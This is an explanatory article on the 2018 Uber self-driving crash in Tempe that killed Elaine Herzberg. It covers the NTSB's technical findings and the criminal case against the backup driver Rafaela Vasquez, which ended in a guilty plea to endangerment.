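# The criminal prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez over the death of Elaine Herzberg

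## The backup driver's job and the crash of 18 March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian recorded as killed in a collision with a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, paid by Uber to watch the road and take over if the system failed. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser crime, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

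The car was a Volvo XC90. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), the division that built and tested the company's self-driving cars, had fitted it with an automated driving system: the sensors, software and controls that steered, accelerated and braked. The system could change lanes, turn and stop at traffic lights by itself, but only on routes that Uber ATG had mapped beforehand, and it needed a human monitor to catch its mistakes. Uber hoped to build a fully autonomous or driverless car, and news reports already used those terms, as in The Week's *Uber was warned of driverless car dangers before fatal crash*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, without assigning legal fault. Its final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*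 (2019), more accurately calls the system "developmental".

### What the backup driver did

The backup driver, whom Uber and the NTSB call the "operator", sat in the driver's seat. Once the automated driving system was on, Uber ATG's procedures required the driver to watch both the road and the system's behaviour, with hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. In an emergency the driver had to take control by steering, braking or accelerating, any of which switched the system off at once. The driver also used a tablet in the middle of the dashboard to log anything unusual outside, mistakes by the system and equipment faults, each with a tap or two.

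Recruits trained for about three weeks. On a closed course, they faced motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians, including jaywalkers. Trainers also programmed the cars to make errors so that recruits had to take control quickly, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), a feature that draws on interviews with Vasquez and her former colleagues.

Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, she worked from 4 p.m. to 2:30 a.m., Friday to Monday, and had spent 152 hours supervising cars in autonomous mode by the night of the crash. She had driven that night's route, an 11.2-mile loop, 73 times.

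### From two people to one

When Vasquez started, each car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other sat alongside with a laptop, monitored the system and recorded anything odd. The two talked constantly. Wired reports that the driver would call out a cyclist or a stop sign, and the partner would confirm that the system had detected it. This gave the driver a reason to keep watching the road, because the partner was waiting for the next call.

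In September and October 2017 Uber ATG merged the two jobs into one, and Vasquez began working alone on 25 October. The company told the NTSB that the new tablet had made logging simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. The division was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and several people there told Wired that management wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles. Uber denied to the magazine that cost played any part. Running more cars with the same staff does reduce labour costs per mile, so the denial fits poorly with what Uber told the NTSB, but this does not prove that saving money was the motive.

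Some employees objected on safety grounds, according to Fortune (2018), which relayed a New York Times report a few days after the crash. Uber answered that the second person had been there for data work, not safety. But Jonathan Barentine, who trained the backup drivers in Tempe, told Wired that a driver would normally go out alone only with more mature versions of the software, and that his colleagues in training were "very uneasy". Under the new arrangement, the one person whose job was to watch the road now had to look away from it to use the tablet.

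### The phone rule and how Uber enforced it

Uber ATG banned backup drivers from using hand-held phones at the wheel. Posters beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe carried the slogan "It can wait". Any physical use of a phone while operating a test car was a "critical" violation, the highest of three disciplinary levels, and the penalty was dismissal. Vasquez had signed a general agreement to follow the driver programme's rules, but the NTSB found no record of her signing the phone policy.

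A camera in every car filmed the driver, so the company could easily check on its drivers. Uber ATG said that managers made random spot checks of the footage, but conceded that these were infrequent and usually followed a report of a broken rule. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* notes that the company could not produce logs showing whether or when the phone checks took place. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. Her disciplinary record was clean, and she had earned a bonus for her work in the last quarter of 2017.

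Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber ATG caught 18 backup drivers breaking the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine, although the wording of its own scheme called for dismissing all 18. The true number of offenders is unknown, because Uber mostly looked at footage after a tip-off and so would mainly have found drivers whom colleagues had noticed.

Two of the dismissed drivers told Wired how they lost their jobs. Adam Caplinger, in Pittsburgh, took a photograph at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. Managers then showed him footage in which he kept typing after the car started moving, which he did not remember doing. Flavio Beltran, who had designed the "It can wait" poster, was dismissed over a picture of an aeroplane's contrail. Both men said they would never have done it with a second person in the car. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but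 Caplinger's lapse of memory is harder to explain by self-interest, since he had already confessed to the photograph.

Automation complacency is a decline in how closely a person monitors an automated system, typically because the system seldom fails. Uber's drivers told Wired that staying alert had been easy in the early days, when the cars seemed to do something alarming every few minutes, but that their attention wandered as the software improved. On Vasquez's last trip, the system handed control back to her once, more than 19 minutes before the crash. She switched it on again about ten seconds later and did not need to touch the controls after that.

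### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager on Uber's self-driving truck programme, emailed a warning to the head of the division, other executives and company lawyers. The email was 890 words long, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). The technology news site The Information broke the story. Miller called the software dangerous and complained that backup drivers lacked proper training and kept their jobs after repeated errors, according to Efrati's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) quotes the email as saying that the cars were "routinely in accidents". One had driven along a pavement for several metres. MyJoyOnline reported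 that Miller said senior managers left the logs of such incidents unread for days or weeks, and that he advised them to cut the fleet by up to 85% and halt testing after every accident. He also asked them to put a second person back in each car.

Miller wrote that in February the cars had suffered damage nearly every other day. The records Uber ATG gave the NTSB show a much lower rate, with 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car. The two counts may not cover the same events, since Uber ATG's leaves out any that happened while a person was driving. Miller's request for a second driver did not depend on the accident rate alone, and on 18 March the cars still went out with one driver each.

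### The last 5.6 seconds

Vasquez was finishing her second loop of the evening, heading north on Mill Avenue in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph. Herzberg was crossing from the central median, on the left. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on. It was dark, but the street had lighting and the road was dry.

To avoid an object, the automated driving system first had to predict where it would go. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The classification normally determined a "goal", the direction in which that kind of object would usually head. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was expected to continue along the lane. The software then projected a path by combining the goal with the object's tracking history, the record of its earlier positions. Two rules turned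 out to be important: the software discarded the tracking history and started again whenever the classification changed, and it treated any object classified as "other" as stationary because that category had no goal.

The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead, and the system classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, registered her as "other", so the system treated her as stationary. At 4.2 seconds the system classified her as a vehicle again, but as a new one without a history, so it still predicted a static path. By 3.9 seconds she had kept that classification long enough to build up some history, and the system predicted that she was a vehicle driving along the lane to the left of the Volvo's.

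From 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before impact, the system switched several times between classifying Herzberg as "vehicle" and "other", and between predicting that she would stay still and that she would travel along the next lane. At 2.6 seconds it classified her as a "bicycle", with no tracking history, and predicted that she would stay still. A tenth of a second later it predicted that the bicycle would travel along the left lane. None of these predicted paths crossed the Volvo's.

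The system had sensed Herzberg for three seconds without predicting that she would cross the road. It needed a series of her positions to detect sideways movement, but it discarded the earlier positions each time it changed her classification. Whenever a classification held briefly, the system assumed she was heading up the road instead of across it.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because she was away from a crosswalk and the designers had made no allowance for jaywalking. It could still have projected a path across the road from her measured speed, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian from one moment to the next. The omission of jaywalking is strange, because Uber ATG had its backup drivers rehearse encounters with jaywalkers, and drivers told the NTSB that they met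 them routinely.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system again classified Herzberg as "other". She was now partly in the Volvo's lane, and the system planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds, it again classified her as a "bicycle". Her predicted path was now fully in the Volvo's lane, and steering around her was no longer possible. The system registered an emergency only then, 4.4 seconds after first detecting her.

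The system then held off braking. Uber ATG defined an emergency as a situation requiring a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the system detected one, it started what the company called action suppression, a one-second delay in which it held back hard braking while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, or while the backup driver took over. The company said it feared false alarms, which would have caused unnecessary violent manoeuvres. That was a reasonable fear for an experimental car in traffic, and other vehicles had already run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times. But the system gave the driver no signal when action suppression began, and the car travelled about 60 feet during that second.

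Action suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact. If braking within the permitted limits could still have prevented the collision, the system would have braked to those limits. If it could not, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact, and Uber ATG relied on the backup driver to do that. Tempe police calculated that the Volvo could have decelerated at 0.92 g on that stretch of road, so the limit came from the software rather than the brakes. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking might have acted, but Uber's installation turned it off whenever the automated driving system was running, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands.

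When the alert sounded, the car was roughly 12 feet from Herzberg. It is unclear from the data whether the gradual slowdown had begun. The car had already lost about 4 mph before the alert because the route called for a right turn at the next junction. Vasquez had been looking down towards the centre console until about a second before impact. The prosecution and the defence later disputed which phone she had been looking at. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched off the automated driving system, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

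## The investigations and the decision not to charge Uber, 2018–2019

Sylvia Moir, Tempe's police chief, gave the first official opinion on the crash within a day, telling the San Francisco Chronicle on 19 March 2018 that Uber was probably not at fault. Jenkins (2018), in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car*, reported that she relied on video from the car's cameras, which she thought might shift the blame to Herzberg. Moir said that Herzberg had come out of the shadows, and that the collision would have been as hard for a human driver to avoid as it was for the computer. She then told the Arizona Republic that the crash was "unavoidable", according to Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*.

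Tempe detectives were already treating the death as a possible crime by 19 March 2018. In an affidavit of that date, one of them asked for a warrant to search the Volvo's data on the ground that vehicular manslaughter had probably taken place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018). On 21 June, Tempe police released their findings, which ran to 318 pages according to Sperling's *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu Before Fatal Self-Driving* (2018). The detectives called the crash "entirely avoidable" and sought a manslaughter charge against Vasquez.

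Moir told Phoenix New Times that perhaps she should have worded her remark differently, and that the Chronicle had taken her out of context. Rick Romley, a former Maricopa County Attorney, told the paper that a lawyer could accuse her of trying to prejudice potential jurors.

She was wrong to trust the video, in which Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much further than the footage suggests, and the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to notice her. On 22 March police put an officer in dark clothing, holding a bicycle, at the edge of the road while a colleague drove the Volvo towards the spot. The colleague could see the officer from 637 feet away. A driver could not expect to see a pedestrian from that far in practice, since the colleague was travelling at 5 mph and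 looking for one.

### The evidence that Vasquez was watching television

Vasquez told police that she had not been using either of her phones. She told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat, and that she had been using the tablet on the dashboard just before the crash. But the tablet's data show that nobody had touched it for about 19 minutes, and video from inside the car shows her taking a phone from a backpack before the trip and putting it at the bottom of the centre console.

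Detectives obtained warrants for records from Hulu, Netflix and Google, which owns YouTube. Netflix and YouTube replied that Vasquez had not been actively watching anything on their services. Hulu first sent another customer's records and corrected the mistake when police asked further questions, according to a Gizmodo article in the AI Incident Database. The correct records showed her account streaming the television talent contest *The Voice* without a break from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip, including the crash at 9:58.

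A streaming record can show that a programme was playing but not whether anyone was watching it, so investigators had to rely on the driver-facing camera, which captured neither Vasquez's phone nor her hands. A detective quoted in azcentral's *Tempe police release report, audio, photo* (2018) noted that she kept looking down towards her right knee and sometimes seemed to smirk or laugh. This is good evidence that something there was entertaining her, although the defence later gave a different account of the streaming and of where she was looking.

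The police and the NTSB each measured how long Vasquez looked down, and their figures differ because they cover different periods. Police analysed nine video clips covering the last 11.8 miles and found that she looked down 204 times, for 6 minutes 47 seconds out of 21 minutes 48 seconds, or 31 percent. Courthouse News describes the 21 minutes 48 seconds as time when the car was moving. The NTSB covered the whole trip on public roads, which lasted almost 39 minutes. It left out 7.5 minutes when the car was standing in traffic and found that she looked down for 34 percent of the remaining 31.5 minutes.

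Vasquez's longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first loop, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue where the car would hit Herzberg 23.5 minutes later. In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The two investigations also differ slightly on when she last looked up. Police put it at half a second before impact, and the NTSB at about one second.

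### Whether an attentive driver could have stopped

Vasquez's looking away matters to the case only if watching the road would have made a difference, a question the NTSB examined in its final report. The Volvo was rounding a gentle curve when its radar first detected Herzberg. Drivers in a curve do not usually look beyond their own lane, so even an attentive one might have missed her then. The car left the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from where it hit her. She had just stepped into the next lane, where an attentive driver would normally have been looking.

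The agency calculated that, from there, a driver had 1.9 seconds to start braking as hard as possible and still stop in time. From the radar's first detection, a driver had 3.5 seconds. The agency summarized this as "2 to 4 seconds" to notice Herzberg and respond.

The agency published the time that the car needed to stop, 2.1 seconds, but not the distance. The distance can be worked out from the car's speed of 44 mph (64.5 feet per second) and the braking of 0.92 g (29.6 feet per second squared) that police measured on that road:

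stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet

A driver could have begun full braking as late as about 1.1 seconds before the expected impact, the time the car would take to cover those 70 feet at 44 mph. A driver leaving the curve had another 173 feet, or about 2.7 seconds, to see Herzberg and press the brake pedal.

The estimate of 2.7 seconds is longer than the NTSB's 1.9 seconds. The agency seems to have subtracted the stopping time from the time left before impact. This gives a low estimate, because a braking car takes longer to reach a given point than one that keeps its speed. The 2.7-second estimate is slightly too high, because brakes take a moment to reach full force.

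The margin shrinks if a driver could not have seen Herzberg from 243 feet. Tempe detectives estimated that 85 percent of motorists could have seen her from 143 feet, according to Phoenix New Times' *Self-Driving Uber Crash ‘Avoidable,’ Driver’s Phone Playing Video Before Woman Struck*. At 44 mph, a driver would then have had only 1.1 seconds to react and still stop before reaching her. But the detectives argued that the car did not have to stop, because braking would have delayed it by 0.57 seconds. Herzberg would have walked another 2.64 feet in that time, and she needed only 2.1 feet to get clear.

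On that calculation, the Volvo would have missed her by about six inches. The Los Angeles Times reported a much larger margin from the same police document, in which an attentive driver reacts at 143 feet and stops 42.6 feet short of her. The two results must assume different reaction times, and the second gives the driver well under a second to react. The NTSB's version is stronger because it does not depend on a six-inch margin or very fast reactions. But it was not available until November 2019, so prosecutors had to make their first decision without it.

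### The conflict of interest and Polk's letter

Tempe is in Maricopa County, so its county attorney, Bill Montgomery, would normally have decided whether to bring charges. But his office had worked with Uber in 2016 on a campaign against drunk driving. To avoid a conflict of interest, he passed the case to Sheila Polk, the county attorney in neighbouring Yavapai County. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

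Polk (2019) replied to Montgomery in a short letter on 4 March 2019. She wrote that her office had reviewed all the evidence "very thoroughly" and found "no basis for criminal liability" for the Uber corporation. She cited no statute, discussed no evidence about the company and gave no legal reasoning. Ruling out charges against Uber removed Montgomery's conflict of interest, so she sent the file back for his office to decide whether to charge anyone else. ABC15's *Yavapai County Attorney clears Uber in deadly self-driving car crash in Tempe* reported that his office would be deciding whether to charge Vasquez.

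Polk also thought the collision video probably did not show events accurately. She recommended that Tempe police hire an expert to work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and when, given the speed and the lighting. This was sensible because the detectives' conclusion depended heavily on their figure of 143 feet.

It is harder to see why Polk could clear Uber before an expert had determined whether an attentive driver could have seen Herzberg in time. If a driver could not have, Vasquez's inattention would not have caused the death, and only the automated driving system, whose sensors had detected Herzberg, could have prevented it. The answer therefore mattered to the case against Uber as well as the one against Vasquez. Polk may have had a good reason for treating the two separately, but she did not give it in the letter.

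Her decision was also narrower than headlines about Uber being "cleared" suggested, because it concerned only the corporation. Prosecutors could still charge individual managers or employees, as Wamsley pointed out in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Wamsley that the letter did not exonerate Uber and revealed little about the liability of such companies in future cases. Uber declined to comment, according to Meyer's *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian’s Self-Driving Car Death* (2019).

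### What a case against Uber would have required

Arizona law allows the prosecution of companies under section 13-305 of the Arizona Revised Statutes, which covers the criminal liability of enterprises. Polk did not mention this provision. The following analysis describes the obstacles a prosecutor would have faced and does not attempt to reconstruct her thinking.

A company can be guilty if it fails to carry out a specific legal duty. This would have been a weak basis for charging Uber, because Arizona imposed hardly any duties on companies testing self-driving cars. A 2015 executive order required only that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, be able to direct its movement if necessary. Another order, issued on 1 March 2018, required companies with a person in the car to obey existing laws. Switching off Volvo's emergency braking did not break federal safety standards either, since they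 did not require cars to have it.

A company can also be guilty through an employee's conduct on its behalf, but generally only for a misdemeanour or petty offence, unless the statute that defines the offence makes companies liable. Homicide is a felony, so even a conviction of Vasquez for killing Herzberg would not have made Uber guilty automatically.

That leaves the conduct of the people in charge. A company commits an offence if its directors, or a manager senior enough to shape its policy, engage in, authorise or recklessly tolerate the criminal conduct. For negligent homicide, a prosecutor would have had to identify such a person and prove that their conduct caused Herzberg's death and was criminally negligent, meaning that they failed to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk and that this failure was a gross deviation from what a reasonable person would have noticed.

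Such a case could have drawn on the move to lone drivers, the 18 phone violations, the delay in emergency braking and Robbie Miller's warning to the head of the division. If an executive understood the danger and carried on, the evidence might even have pointed to recklessness.

Uber's lawyers could have made a serious argument that Vasquez's choice, not a decision by management, caused the death. The company banned phones, trained its drivers to expect jaywalkers and paid her to watch the road, and she broke its rules. The 18 earlier violations would have hurt that argument, because a company is usually still responsible for the result of a lapse it can foresee. Still, a prosecutor would have had to prove to a jury beyond reasonable doubt that a particular senior person's failure was gross and not just poor management. The case would have been difficult, but the public evidence does not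 clearly show that there was "no basis" for one.

### The NTSB's findings of November 2019

The NTSB adopted its final report on 19 November 2019, eight months after Polk's letter. The board determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her personal phone visually distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed three contributing failures by Uber ATG: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of backup drivers and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three to the company's poor safety culture.

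Uber ATG, the company's self-driving division, had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. The division did not follow its own rules on drug testing either. It never tested Vasquez, before she started or after the crash, although her supervisor came to the scene and could have asked her to take a test. A police specialist who examined her that night saw no reason to test her, and the National Transportation Safety Board ruled out impairment as a factor. The board treated the missing tests as a sign of how the company was run.

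The agency also criticized Uber's decision to turn off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking without fully replacing its functions. Volvo simulated the crash with that system switched on, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. With no action from the simulated driver, the system sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the 20 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph, compared with 39 mph in the real crash.

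Volvo had an interest in a good result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, tried the manoeuvre on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

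By the time Uber ATG resumed testing in December 2018, it had resolved the technical conflicts that had led it to turn Volvo's system off. It had changed its radars' frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's commands would take priority, so that both could run together. Uber ATG also simulated the crash with its newer software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 290 feet and braked in time.

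The NTSB named two further contributing factors, one of which was the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight. Unlike California, Arizona did not require companies to get a permit to test cars with a driver inside, so no official had checked how Uber planned to keep its drivers attentive. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but by November 2019 it had not changed its requirements, so another company could still have tested cars there as Uber had. The NTSB recommended that the state require companies to submit an application, including a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers, and have experts review it.

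The other factor was Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Arizona law required her to use a crosswalk or give way to traffic, and signs on the central median told pedestrians not to cross. But the median had a brick path that seemed to invite people to cross there. The city later removed the path, and Herzberg's husband and daughter sued Tempe over it. Tests found methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood at a level that, in the agency's view, strongly indicated impairment. The agency wrote in its formal findings only that drug use had "possibly" affected her judgment, but in its statement of probable cause it called her "the impaired pedestrian", which is more certain than the evidence allows. Her mistake also did not remove a driver's duty under Arizona law to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians.

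The NTSB's findings did not decide anyone's legal guilt. The agency uses "probable cause" to mean its explanation of an accident, not the standard that police must meet to arrest someone. Federal regulations define its investigations as fact-finding, not as a way to determine liability. Federal law also bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages over that accident. The agency's description of the ban does not mention criminal trials, but a prosecutor would still have to prove any charge with evidence and witnesses, and could not rely on the agency's conclusions.

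The NTSB cannot force companies or states to act on its recommendations. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, testimony prepared for a Senate committee, its chairman, Sumwalt (2019), stressed that the agency was not a regulator and did not set operating standards. The decision about Vasquez remained with the Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which had regained the case in March and had not yet charged her.

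## The charge, the defence and the guilty plea, 2020–2026

A Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez in August 2020, nine months after the NTSB's final report. The charge became public on 15 September. She pleaded not guilty to one count of negligent homicide and was to await trial outside jail with an ankle monitor, according to KJZZ's *Negligent Homicide Charges Filed In Tempe Self-Driving Uber Death* (2020).

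Allister Adel, who had succeeded Bill Montgomery as county attorney, presented the case as a matter of ordinary road safety. She called distracted driving "an issue of great importance in our community", as Voice Media Group's *Uber Backup Driver Indicted in 2018 Self-Driving Crash That Killed Woman* reported. Vasquez's lawyers later argued that she had not been driving.

### What prosecutors had to prove

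The Arizona State Legislature's *13-1102. Negligent homicide; classification* makes it a class 4 felony to cause another person's death with criminal negligence. Prosecutors had to prove that Vasquez's conduct caused Herzberg's death and that her failure to perceive the risk was a gross deviation from the care that "a reasonable person would observe in the situation", as worded in *Negligent Homicide in Arizona (A.R.S. §13-1102)*, a guide by the law firm DM Cantor. That standard depends on the situation, and Vasquez was supervising a car that drove itself.

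A grand jury decides only whether there is probable cause to charge someone, and the defence cannot cross-examine the witnesses. Kasey Marsland, a Tempe detective, gave the jurors the prosecution's account. Vasquez's lawyers, Marci Kratter and Albert Morrison, later quoted from the transcript in court filings. Their *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* reports that Marsland addressed causation by testifying that an average person could have stopped in time and that the crash "should have been easily avoided".

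To show negligence, he testified that Vasquez had been watching *The Voice* on a phone near her right knee, although Uber strictly prohibited drivers from using their phones. Kratter and Morrison (2022) add in *Demand For Dismissal* that he claimed to have seen her on the car's video looking there at least 166 times, sometimes smiling or laughing. The jurors' questions fill half of the 50-page transcript.

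News reports differ on the sentence she faced. Wired gives four to eight years in prison, while Scripps News' *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* gives a minimum of one year. Both figures fit Arizona's sentencing statutes. For a first offence, section 13-702 allows between one year and three years nine months for a class 4 felony, and the judge can grant probation instead. If the crime involved the use of a dangerous instrument, section 13-704 sets a range of four to eight years for the same class, without probation.

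Wired reports that the charge was negligent homicide "with a dangerous instrument", presumably the car, so its sentencing figure is the better one. If a jury had convicted Vasquez as charged, the judge would have had to send her to prison for at least four years.

### The challenge to the indictment

On 5 July 2021 Kratter and Morrison asked the court to send the case back to a grand jury. In Arizona, a defendant making this request must show that the grand jury proceedings were unfair, and cannot argue that the evidence was too weak. Proceedings can be unfair if, for example, prosecutors explained the law badly, used misleading testimony or withheld "clearly exculpatory" evidence, meaning evidence strong enough to deter the jurors from finding probable cause. This may be why the motion so often accuses Marsland of concealing things.

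Much of what the lawyers wanted the jurors to hear was about Uber. Marsland had not told them that the cars used to carry two people, that the software made no allowance for jaywalking or that Volvo's own braking system would probably have prevented the crash. He also left out that a technical program manager at Uber had called Tempe police and, in a recorded 48-minute conversation, warned a detective not to trust the company. The manager said that other backup drivers had fallen asleep in the cars, and that Uber had built software to warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel, then removed it. But he also said that Vasquez might bear some of the blame, which makes the call less helpful to her than the motion suggests.

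Evidence against Uber would not by itself have cleared Vasquez, because a death can have more than one cause. Arizona's basic test of causation is whether the death would have happened without the defendant's conduct. According to the motion, the transcript does not show that prosecutors explained this test to the jurors. The complaint was fair, given how many failures contributed to the death, but the test would not have helped Vasquez if an attentive driver could have stopped.

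Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, had a better argument about the standard of care. The NTSB had called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, a term that appears 18 times in its report, but nobody mentioned the idea to the grand jury. The lawyers argued that the jurors should have compared her with other people supervising automated cars, not with ordinary drivers, and that a typical lapse cannot be a gross deviation from the standard of care.

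They were right about the comparison, but their conclusion does not follow. The law measures a defendant against a reasonable person, and most people in a job may take a risk that a reasonable person would avoid. The kind of lapse also matters. Someone's attention may drift involuntarily after hours of uneventful driving, but watching a television programme would be a choice, even if boredom prompted it.

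The motion also attacks Marsland's account of how quickly a driver could have reacted. He told the jurors that he always used the uppermost published value, to cover as many people as possible. According to Kratter and Morrison, his own report gave a published range of 0.6 to 1.25 seconds, but he based his testimony on 0.5 seconds, a figure he had estimated from Vasquez's eye movements. His report put the car's speed at 43.5 mph (63.8 feet per second) and its braking distance at 68.5 feet, so the two reaction times give different stopping distances:

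reaction time of 0.5 seconds: 63.8 × 0.5 + 68.5 ≈ 100 feet

reaction time of 1.25 seconds: 63.8 × 1.25 + 68.5 ≈ 148 feet

Marsland assumed that a driver would first have seen Herzberg from 143 feet away. The quicker driver would have stopped about 43 feet short of her, the result the Los Angeles Times reported in 2018. The slower driver would have reached the point of impact at about 12 mph.

Kratter and Morrison say that the slower driver would have hit Herzberg. But this appears to be the case in which detectives calculated that braking would have delayed the car enough for her to walk clear by six inches. The lawyers also argue that she was walking faster than Marsland testified, which would widen that gap.

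They also complained that the jurors never heard the NTSB's estimate that a driver would have noticed Herzberg from 243 feet. That estimate hurts their case, because even the slower driver, noticing her at that distance, would have stopped about 95 feet short of her. Marsland misled the jurors about his method if the motion describes his report correctly, but he was probably right that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash.

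Other complaints concerned what a driver on that road should have expected. Marsland called it a "high pedestrian area". The city had counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists there in 24 hours, but a nearby venue sold 1,418 concert tickets that day, compared with 113 on the night of the crash. He also told the jurors that the nearest street light was 20 to 30 feet from the point of impact, but the NTSB had measured 47 feet. These errors made Vasquez's inattention look somewhat worse than it was, but Uber had trained her to expect jaywalkers even on quiet roads.

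Prosecutors responded that Vasquez could present her "alternative account of the events" at trial, and that they did not have to put every possible defence to a grand jury. A judge denied the motion, according to ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash* (2022). The ruling left the indictment in place but did not establish what Vasquez had been looking at.

Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, tried again on 13 June 2022 in a letter to Rachel Mitchell, by then the county attorney. A week earlier, her office had moved to dismiss another prosecutor for excessive charging and failing to review evidence. The lawyers argued that Vasquez's prosecutors had made the same mistakes and demanded that Mitchell drop the case. Her office told ABC15 that the judge had already ruled on the issues.

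### The two phones

In both the motion and the letter, the lawyers' main claim was that detectives had confused Vasquez's two phones. Their account also differed from what she had told the NTSB in 2018:

| Account | Personal phone | Work phone | What she was looking at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez to the NTSB, 2018 | In her purse | On the passenger seat | The tablet on the dashboard |
| Prosecution | Near her right knee | Not part of its case | *The Voice* |
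| Defence, 2021–2022 | On the passenger seat | Near her right knee | Work messages |

Vasquez's work phone had a black case, and her personal phone had a shiny gold one. Police extracted the data from both and found the Hulu app on the gold phone. The only media app on the black phone was YouTube, and YouTube had reported no viewing around the time of the crash. According to Kratter and Morrison, the video from inside the car shows Vasquez putting the black phone near her knee at the start of the trip. The video also shows her taking the gold phone after the crash from what appears to be the passenger seat, and the phone data confirm that she used it for her calls.

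If the video shows this, it badly damages the prosecution's account, because Hulu was streaming to the other phone. Prosecutors could have disputed the lawyers' description of the footage, but according to Kratter and Morrison, one of them said only that it was the "defense's position" that Vasquez had not been watching Hulu, at a settlement conference before Judge David Garbarino. The NTSB also concluded that she was looking at her personal phone, but the lawyers say it relied on the police for much of this evidence. Tempe police stood by their investigation when Phoenix New Times asked about the motion for its article *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?*

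The lawyers did not deny that *The Voice* was playing. They said Vasquez was only listening to it, through the car's Bluetooth, and cited a document to show that Uber allowed this. Listening could explain the smiles and laughter, but not why she kept looking down. The lawyers attributed that to Slack, a workplace messaging app. They said Uber required drivers to follow Slack messages constantly on their work phones and respond promptly, or face a reprimand.

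The evidence for the Slack explanation is weak. The lawyers produced no messages from that night. They believed that the software police used in 2018 could not detect Slack messages on a phone, but Slack also keeps messages on its servers, which were another place to look. In their motion, they placed the app on both phones in one passage and only on the work phone in another. They also conceded that Uber told drivers not to touch their phones in the car, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to respond promptly.

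Vasquez's statements to the NTSB are a bigger problem for the defence. They conflict with her lawyers' account of where both phones were and what she was looking at. If Uber required her to read Slack at the wheel, she had good reason to tell investigators. Wired reports that Uber's lawyer attended the interview and that Uber was paying for Vasquez's lawyer. This may have made her reluctant to blame the company, but there is no evidence that it affected her answers. The tablet's data also cast doubt on the explanation she gave the NTSB, although she could have looked at the screen without touching it.

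Even if Vasquez was reading Slack, she sometimes looked away for too long. According to the motion, Uber allowed drivers to take their eyes off the road for up to five seconds to do their tasks. Her last look down before the crash lasted about that long, but her longest that night was 26.5 seconds.

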